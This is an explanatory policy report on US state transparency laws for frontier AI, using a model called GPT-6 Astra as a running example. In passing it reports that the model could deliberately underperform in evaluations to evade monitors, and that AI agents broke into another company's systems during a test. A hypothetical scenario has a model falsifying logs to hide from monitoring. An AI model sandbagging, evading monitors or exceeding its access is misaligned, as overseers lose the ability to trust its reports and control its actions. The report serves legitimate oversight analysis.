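# Transparency requirements for dangerous AI capabilities, and how they differ from licensing and bans

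## What are dangerous capabilities, and why do outsiders know so little about them?

Transparency requirements for dangerous AI capabilities legally oblige the companies that build the most capable AI models to tell the public (disclosure) or a government body (reporting) what harmful things those models can do, how the companies tested for these capabilities and what they are doing about them. California and New York have enacted such requirements. The companies still decide whether to build and release a model, whereas a licence or a ban would take that decision away from them.

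The case for transparency requirements starts with the fact that the company that builds a model learns what the model can do before anyone else, and sometimes learns it late. Most of the terms used in this area come from the companies' own practice, and one model, GPT-6 Astra, illustrates nearly all of them.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. One example is Astra, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on 3 September 2026. A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to mass harm, such as expert help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or evading the developer's control. Astra's is hacking. With the right tools, it can find security flaws unknown to the software's makers (zero-days) and write programs that use them to break in (exploits). Defenders want the same ability. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches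 GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used a related model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity and has begun to fix.

A capability evaluation tests whether, and how well, a model can do something dangerous. In one evaluation, OpenAI's Astra was given 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. It scored 55.78%, while human virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports these figures. It is a transparency report, the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards. A safety framework comes earlier and covers many models. It is the developer's written policy on which capabilities it tests for, what level counts as dangerous, and what it will do if a model reaches that level. OpenAI's is called the *Preparedness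 Framework* (2025). Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. OpenAI ran Astra internally as a coding agent, a program that carries out software work on its own, first under restrictions and then more broadly.

### How a developer finds out that a model is dangerous

AI models acquire their abilities through training rather than having them programmed in one by one. OpenAI, for example, trains its models on large and varied data, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a reward. Skill at repairing code overlaps with skill at attacking it, so training a model for one can also improve the other. Developers find out which abilities have emerged when they test the model or one of the intermediate versions (checkpoints) saved during training.

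The tests have to measure separately what the model can do when nothing restricts it and what an ordinary user can get it to do. For the first measurement, OpenAI commits to testing a version that almost never refuses a request, with the best supporting software available. For the second, testers restore the trained refusals, the automatic filters that block answers, and the monitoring of accounts. The results can differ greatly. In its default configuration, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks that involved building proof-of-concept exploits. It completed 92% under Daybreak Blue, the access that OpenAI gives to vetted security professionals. Someone with an ordinary account would see only the weaker performance and could easily conclude that the model is bad at building exploits.

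Refusals can also mislead the developer. On a set of 60 questions about the unwritten know-how behind biological weapons, Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% expert baseline that OpenAI uses as a warning line. But Astra had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI published both scores and took the cautious choice of basing its assessment on the higher one. A less careful company could have published only the lower score, and readers could not have known that refusals had reduced it.

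Next comes the comparison with a threshold. OpenAI's framework covers three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research itself). Each has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the Critical level opens a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

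- It can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, and build working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Neither condition is a numerical threshold, so someone has to judge whether the evidence meets them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into exploits, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw from memory and used that to break in. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component that runs web-page code in Chrome. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra far outperformed its predecessor,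 GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that nobody had planted.

The strongest evidence came from OpenAI's security experts, who had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory without any hints. Astra escaped the browser's sandbox after 29 hours, but the experts later found that this build lacked some of the public version's defences. It escaped the sandbox of the official release after 12 more hours. It also took full control of the operating system from an ordinary account within 12 hours.

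Irregular, an outside security company that OpenAI engaged, reported less dramatic results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two findings may be compatible, since the targets and working conditions differed. Outsiders cannot determine whether they are, because OpenAI withholds the product names and configurations. OpenAI has a decent reason to withhold them, since the flaws may still be unfixed.

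For the final decision, the framework has staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report and the planned protections into a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews both and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. No outside body has a vote. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing a model rated High, and must also have them during development if the rating is Critical. For Critical cyber capability, the 2025 text also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

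The public part of the process lasted less than four weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and that it was pausing internal work with the model that fell short of stricter security rules. On 1 September it declared the threshold met, the first time it had done so for any model. It also reported that it had stopped some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after a separate security incident. It had then continued with smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large training run on 28 August. On 3 September it released Astra, with the most advanced cyber functions open only to a small group. GPT-6 Cyber, which followed in November, has the same rating. OpenAI wrote the rule, judged whether its own safeguards satisfied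 it and set the release date.

### Why outsiders know so little

Part of the problem is speed. The August announcement rested on evaluations from "the past few days" and on a conclusion OpenAI had reached the night before. In April 2025 the company had written that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. Eleven days after the Astra announcement, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. OpenAI published its suspicion within a day, so it may well have been as open as it could be. But OpenAI chose whether and when to tell the public about Astra's abilities.

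The developer also chooses, runs and retires most of the tests. For several of its new tests of Critical biological ability, OpenAI set provisional pass marks after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that setting them is difficult. Government testers are also limited by the access and time they get. The UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that examines frontier models, measured abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, such as solving hard problems without writing out its reasoning, but did not directly test whether the model gets past monitors. It could not complete the tests in which the model acts over many steps, and it cautioned that limited time had kept its analysis shallow. The public receives only a summary of the safeguards, because the full Safeguards Report contains details that would help attackers.

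A company may also use a model internally before releasing it. During a test of hacking skill that summer, agents running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved, but according to Axios an unreleased OpenAI model was. That model harmed a third party before any customer could use it, so a reporting duty that began only at public release would have come too late.

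OpenAI has since given some outsiders access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November 2026, names four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will examine its models and monitoring from the inside. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's account of the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from a report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that the assessors have narrow assignments and no access to the company's internal chat. They had expected more because chief executive Sam Altman promised "employee-like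 access" in September. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Developers don't fully know what their models can do either. OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound, since better prompting, longer runs or additional training might reveal greater capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. Astra did this under instruction, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that it breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. A duty to disclose can only give the public what the company already knows, although a law could also require the company to investigate further.

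### Why laws count computing power and revenue

A legislature that wants to regulate dangerous models must first define which companies the law covers. The obvious criterion is how dangerous a company's models are, which nobody knows before testing them. OpenAI can use a criterion like this in its own policy, which applies to any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. The same wording in a statute would let each company decide whether the law applied to it, using evidence that only the company has.

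US state laws therefore count the arithmetic operations that go into training and draw the line at 10^26. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with one trillion parameters would exceed the computing threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Training at that scale is expensive, so the threshold exempts universities and small firms. Models trained with more computing power have also generally been more capable. California reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, on the reasoning that these companies can afford to comply.

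Both measures are imperfect. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before, so a model below the compute line may come to match older ones above it. The compute count also leaves out computing power used after training, as in the browser attack, where Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once over 41 hours of work. Nor does the count reflect access. The version of Astra that completed 2.4% of the exploit tasks had the same training as the version that completed 92%. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation) and obtain some of its abilities with far fewer operations. The revenue measure misses a well-funded young company that has nothing to sell yet. A model can also cross the compute line without being good at anything dangerous. But a company and a regulator can check both numbers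 without first agreeing on how dangerous the model is.

### The tools a government has

Governments have several tools and often combine them. They can rely on voluntary promises, such as Altman's pledge on outside assessors, which no statute requires the company to keep. Transparency requirements legally oblige a company to inform the public or a government body, but let it decide whether to train and release a model. In an independent audit, an outside body checks whether a developer's statements are true and whether it follows its own policy. Binding safety standards prescribe what a developer must do, such as how it must protect a model against theft. Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it occurs, if a court finds the developer responsible. Under licensing, a company may not train or release a model until an authority has approved it. A ban forbids an activity or a kind of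 model outright.

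## What do the enacted transparency laws require?

Three US states have enacted transparency requirements for frontier models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, take effect on 1 January 2027. According to a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three use the same core template. Long passages of the New York and Illinois acts repeat SB 53 word for word.

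### Whom SB 53 covers and what it counts as catastrophic

SB 53 imposes duties on two groups of companies. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer with no sales is therefore "large" if a parent company with enough revenue controls it, but not if its funding comes from minority investors.

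The count of operations includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the original training run. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations therefore passes the 10^26 threshold if its developer later spends another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer under the law when it starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26, perhaps months before it has a finished model to test.

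Nearly every duty in the act refers to "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, through the way its developer builds, stores, uses or releases it, will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes property losses above $1 billion. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

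- giving expert-level help in the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that anyone could find elsewhere in substantially similar form. It also excludes risks from combining a model with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

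These thresholds are far lower than those in OpenAI's own framework, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under California's definition without reaching what OpenAI calls severe harm. But California's definition covers hacking only when the model carries out the attack without meaningful human oversight. It seems to exclude an attack that a criminal directs himself using exploits a model wrote, even if the damage runs to billions of dollars.

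### The published framework

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish on its website a frontier AI framework, which is the statute's name for a safety framework. The document has to describe how the company approaches ten matters:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting and testing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
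3. applying safeguards in response to those tests;
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the trained numbers that make up the model) against theft or tampering;
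8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself internally so that all this happens;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

The act requires developers to describe their approach but does not specify what a good approach would be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), states that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only makes developers explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company may choose its own thresholds and set them high. Under the fifth heading, it could presumably write that it uses no outside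 testers.

SB 53 requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes, so breaking a rule in that framework violates state law. OpenAI's conditional promise to halt development at the Critical cyber level was voluntary when the company wrote it, but if such a promise is in a company's SB 53 framework, the state can penalise the company for breaking it. The company can still change the promise before breaking it, as long as it publishes the change and a reason within 30 days. The requirement also gives companies an incentive to be vague, since a precise commitment is easier to break, and easier to prove broken, than a general one.

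### The report at release

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is for the third party to develop or evaluate it. The definition does not depend on how many people get access, so selling the model to a few selected customers counts as deployment. A restricted launch like the one OpenAI chose for Astra's most advanced cyber functions can therefore trigger the duty.

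Every frontier developer has to include seven facts: its website, a way for people to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these reveals whether the model is dangerous. Large frontier developers must add summaries of four further things:

- the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their framework;
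- the results;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
- the other steps they took to follow the framework for this model.

A system card that contains this information satisfies the duty. The statute does not name a test that a company must run, require raw results, or set a minimum time between the report and the release.

Companies may redact what they need to in order to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the full version for five years. OpenAI's decision to withhold the names of the products Astra attacked would probably qualify.

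SB 53 also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their framework. The ban is not limited to the required documents, so it appears to cover blog posts and interviews too. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

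OpenAI was open about Astra's two biology scores. A company that published only the lower score as evidence that its model was safe, knowing that refusals had lowered it, would risk violating the ban. But to enforce the ban, the attorney general would have to find out about the higher score, and SB 53 provides no routine inspection that would uncover it.

### Confidential reports to the state

Developers don't have to publish the public report for a model until they deploy it outside the company. But every three months, large frontier developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. A company may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing.

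The duty to summarise covers "any assessment", so a company that made no assessment has nothing to summarise. However, the company's framework must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, and the company must follow that framework. If the framework requires little assessment, the summaries will contain little information.

Critical safety incidents are the other matter for the Office of Emergency Services. All frontier developers, large or not, must report them within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company has 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The act recognises four kinds of incident:

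- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

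The list sets a high bar for mandatory reporting. If a thief copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would have no duty under this section to report the theft until it led to injury. A break-in at another company by an AI agent, like the one at Hugging Face, would qualify only if it caused injury or catastrophic harm, or involved the kind of deception described in the last item. That item is the only one that can cover near misses, which are the most important events for an early-warning system to capture. Companies may report less serious events voluntarily, and the statute encourages them to report incidents with models below the compute threshold.

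Both kinds of report go through a secure online portal, which is linked from the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Members of the public can also use the portal to report incidents. California's public records law does not apply to the reports, so a journalist cannot request them. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual report on incidents, using only anonymised and aggregated information.

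### Employees and penalties

An employee who worked on the tests is much more likely than an outside reader to notice a false summary. SB 53 therefore protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to silence them, or retaliate against them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. They may take the information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but the section does not mention journalists.

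Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. An employee who makes a report gets a monthly update on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the reports and responses every quarter, except for an officer or director whom the report accuses. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the protected activity contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. An employee who wins can recover attorney's fees.

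Accounts of the maximum fine differ, some giving $10 million and others $1 million. The enacted text in the AGORA copy settles it: up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The larger figure comes from an earlier version of the bill. Four kinds of violation carry the penalty:

- failing to publish or send a required document;
- making a prohibited false statement;
- failing to report an incident;
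- failing to follow one's own framework.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company that just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, though penalties for several violations could add up.

The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish the basic report, report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so. Its employees can still sue over retaliation.

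### What SB 53 leaves to the developer

Suppose a company reports in its quarterly summary that a model its engineers already use daily can evade the company's monitoring. The Office of Emergency Services can read the summary, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand more tests, require a particular safeguard or order the company to switch the model off. The company also needs no one's approval to release the model. The attorney general can sue for money if the company lied, stayed silent or broke its own framework, but the act provides for injunctions only to protect employees against retaliation. It also sets no safety standard against which an official could judge the model. Other laws still apply, so a court might halt a dangerous product on different grounds.

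The legislature deliberately made SB 53 less demanding than its 2024 predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as a "very light-touch" successor, and lawmakers weakened it further before the final vote to address objections. They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and whistleblower protection for contractors. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. They also stopped requiring companies to publish assessments of internal use, which now go to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence instead.

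### Where New York and Illinois differ

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original text with one modelled on California's. Illinois followed in July 2026. All three acts have the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, the same ten headings for the framework and the same contents for the transparency report. Their main differences are these:

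| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours, as in New York |
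| Alternative to quarterly internal-use summaries | Any reasonable schedule the company specifies | A schedule the office agrees to | A schedule the agency agrees to |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | As in New York, and also for a missed audit |
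| Duties that a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with copies to the state | The whole act, if the federal standard includes audits |

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline differs from California's in when it starts as well as in its length. Under the amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 72 hours start when a company determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, even if its investigation is unfinished.

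New York prohibits large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the administrative costs. This registration rule differs from a licence because the office does not assess the model, and the act lists no ground for refusing a complete statement. The act specifies only that the statement include the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons. A company that fails to file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of any other penalty under the act. Illinois has nearly the same rule.

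The more important New York addition may be the power to make rules, which allows the law's duties to grow without a new statute. The office can adopt regulations to implement the act and consider further reporting or publication requirements, for instance about what a company learned after an incident. California's disaster agency has no comparable general power, and the state's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature update the definitions of who is covered. But the final RAISE Act dropped the audits and whistleblower protection in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also exempts academic research at accredited New York universities.

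The annual audit sets Illinois apart. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's briefing, describes it as a move from developers' own documents to independent verification. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each large frontier developer must retain an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company published. The company may require the auditor to read them on company premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

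The auditor then reports whether the company "substantially complied" with the section of the act that contains the framework, the transparency report, the internal-use summaries and the ban on false statements. In the report, the auditor must explain material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The audit could reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised or misreported the result. But the auditor need not assess whether the promised test was any good or whether the company set its danger threshold sensibly, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework should pass.

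Illinois also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, so that outsiders can check and compare them more easily. Illinois lets only the state, not cities, regulate frontier models. California also overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### When a federal standard can replace state duties

A company under all three laws has to send similar information to three state bodies, and a federal rule might add a fourth recipient. Each act has a clause to reduce this duplication, and the three clauses work the same way. The state body first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent. A developer then declares that it intends to comply with the state duty by meeting that federal standard. The state treats the developer as compliant as long as it meets the standard, and failing to meet it violates the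 state act.

If a state designates a federal guidance document and a company opts into it, the company can face a state penalty for departing from it. Such documents ordinarily bind nobody, so a voluntary federal standard could become enforceable in California without Congress passing a law.

California's clause covers only incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal document if its incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and if the document aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A company that opts in satisfies the state's section on incident reporting, but it must still publish its framework and transparency reports and send the state its internal-use summaries. The federal document does not have to require any report to California, so the state might not learn of incidents that companies report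 only to the federal government. New York's clause has the same scope but avoids this problem by requiring companies to send the state copies of their federal incident reports when they file them.

Illinois offers companies more relief than California and New York do, but on stricter terms. Its agency must designate federal documents that qualify, while the agencies in the other two states may choose whether to do so. A company that opts in to a designated document satisfies the entire Illinois act. A federal document qualifies only if it has equivalent rules on incident reporting, an equivalent approach to assessing, detecting or mitigating catastrophic risk, and a requirement for independent audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's own. A federal law that copied California's SB 53 exactly would not qualify, because SB 53 doesn't require audits.

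The states offer these clauses voluntarily, and a state body has to act before a company can use them. By contrast, if a federal law preempts, or overrides, state law, the state duties lapse whether or not the federal law contains anything equivalent. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### A worked calendar

A hypothetical developer had $2 billion in revenue in 2027 and operates in all three states. It trains a model in early 2028, uses it internally for three months, releases it and then has an incident. The example assumes that the three acts remain in force as enacted, that no federal standard has replaced any of their duties, and that the company sends its internal-use summaries at the end of each calendar quarter.

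**Before 10 January 2028**, the company has a framework on its website and current disclosure statements on file in New York and Illinois, and it has paid both states' fees. It does not have to announce that it is about to train a new model or how large the model will be.

Training starts on **10 January**. The company tests intermediate versions if its framework commits it to doing so. The summary it sends on 31 March covers the older models that its staff already use, but can leave out the new one because it is not yet in use.

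On **1 May**, training ends and engineers throughout the company start using the model as a coding agent. The company had to do whatever review its framework promises for extensive internal use before this, but it files nothing that day.

The next quarterly summary is due on **30 June**. If the company has assessed the catastrophic risk from using the new model internally, it sends a confidential summary to each state. The states may first learn of the model from this summary, 60 days after the engineers began working with it, and the public still does not know about it.

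On 20 July, the company decides that one safeguard in its framework is too strict and deletes it. It has until 19 August to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change.

On **1 August**, the company releases the model and publishes the transparency report, with machine-readable risk summaries for Illinois. No official has to read the report before the release. As worded, the 30-day rule would let the company wait another 18 days to publish the amended framework, but the transparency report must be truthful about the steps the company took to follow the framework.

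**10 September, 9 a.m.** Engineers find evidence in the logs that the model may have been falsifying its records to hide actions from the company's monitoring system, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody has been hurt. The evidence is enough for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, so the reports to New York and Illinois are due by 9 a.m. on 13 September. The engineers confirm the finding on 14 September, after both deadlines have passed. California's 15 days run from discovery, so its report is due on 25 September if discovery means finding the logs, or on 29 September if it means confirming the finding. A cautious company would use the earlier date. If the engineers had found an imminent danger to someone's life, the company would have had until 9 a.m. on 11 September to alert the police or another suitable authority.

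On 1 December, the Illinois auditor delivers its report. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy by 31 December. If the company missed Illinois's September deadline, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

In **January 2029**, the annual state reports on incidents are due, and they omit the company's name. Customers have been able to use the model since August, unless the company chose to withdraw it.

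## What should a report on dangerous capabilities contain, and who should read it?

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results whenever they release a new frontier model. None of the acts specifies how much a summary must contain, so a company could probably comply with a few sentences. How much outsiders learn depends on what the company puts in the summary and on whether anyone with more access reads a fuller version.

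### One result, reported in two ways

Suppose a company tests a new model for its ability to help with biological weapons. It could publish this fictional statement:

> We tested the model extensively for biological risks, with the help of outside experts. It did not reach our threshold for dangerous capability, and we have applied strong safeguards.

It could also describe the same test like this:

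> We asked the model 150 unpublished questions on troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. A version that we trained not to refuse had web search and ten attempts at each question. Its most frequent answer was correct on 90 questions (60%). Our threshold is 65%, the average score of specialist virologists, because an attacker who cannot recruit a specialist could instead use a model that performs as well as one. The version we are releasing answered 6 questions correctly and refused nearly all the others. An outside team we hired spent 40 hours trying to get past the refusals and raised the number of correct answers from 6 to 81. Four employees and two outside virologists ran the tests over nine days, on a version saved two weeks before release. Written questions do not show whether the model could guide a novice through laboratory work.

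Both statements are true, but a reader of the short one would probably assume that the model fell comfortably below the threshold. The long one gives enough detail to work out that eight more correct answers would have put the model over, a gap that luck could explain on a test of only 150 questions. If the questions are a fair sample of the problems that matter, the score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 150) = 0.04, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 68%. The threshold falls inside that interval, so the test cannot establish that the model is below it. A good report would print the interval, but a reader who knows the number of questions can calculate it.

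The result with safeguards is just as easy to misread. The model gave 6 correct answers out of 150 with safeguards on, but outsiders who spent a working week trying to get past them got 81. A company that published only the first figure would be reporting only what happens when people give up after the model refuses.

The testers' effort matters most when the score is low. If the company had allowed one attempt per question and no web search, the model might have scored 35%, and the short statement would have read the same. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an early proposal on what companies should report and to whom, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) therefore ask for much more than scores. For biology, they want the test methods, team size, participants' skills, and details of any fine-tuning and scaffolding (the software and tools that testers build around a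 model). They also want to know how much the model improves on methods that don't involve AI, which even the long statement omits. With its score of 60%, the model would add little to the danger if biology students with a search engine scored 58% on the same questions, but a lot if they scored 20%.

If a report lists the abilities tested, readers can spot the ones the company skipped. For cybersecurity, Kolt and colleagues list finding and exploiting flaws, building malware, social engineering such as phishing, breaking cryptographic systems, and self-replication. Their biology list runs from supplying information to giving practical help with making and using a dangerous agent. The fictional test covers a small part of that list.

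The report should explain its choice of threshold so that readers can dispute the reasoning. Someone might object to the 65% line because a model scoring 50% is available to thousands of people at once, whereas a specialist is not. Nobody could raise that objection to the short statement, which gives neither a number nor a reason. In its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls for a federal law requiring developers to express their thresholds in terms of model behaviour or test results. Developers would also have to explain why their testing techniques are good enough and specify the point at which they notify the federal authorities.

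A report should explain how the company tested its model as well as give the scores, because two competent teams can get very different scores from the same model. In a more mature field, a company could just name a standard test, but AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study for Governor Newsom. The study recommends that policymakers set clear standards for what companies publish, and that others be able to verify it.

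### Who can do what with the information

Members of the public can act on a report without anyone's permission. A hospital can decide not to buy the model, a journalist can ask why last year's test has disappeared, and an academic can rerun a public benchmark on the released version. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds that disclosures create a record people can use to check later claims, and that companies may compete to look careful. But the public cannot check the most important number in the fictional report, the 60%, because the company will not release the version of the model that produced it.

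Governments can act on information that is too dangerous to publish. If a company reports in confidence that its model can break into a common type of industrial control system, officials can warn the operators and help them fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. They can also ask for further tests or revise safety standards that the finding has made obsolete.

Reporting works only if officials understand what they are reading. Kolt and colleagues want government recipients to have the security to protect the information, the technical competence to analyse it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially. Few agencies have all of these. Cyber results might go to a cybersecurity agency and biological results to a biosecurity agency. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock see reporting duties as part of the solution, since a government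 that has to collect, analyse and share such information gets better at it. That is plausible, but it means the early reports will probably go to people who are still learning how to use them.

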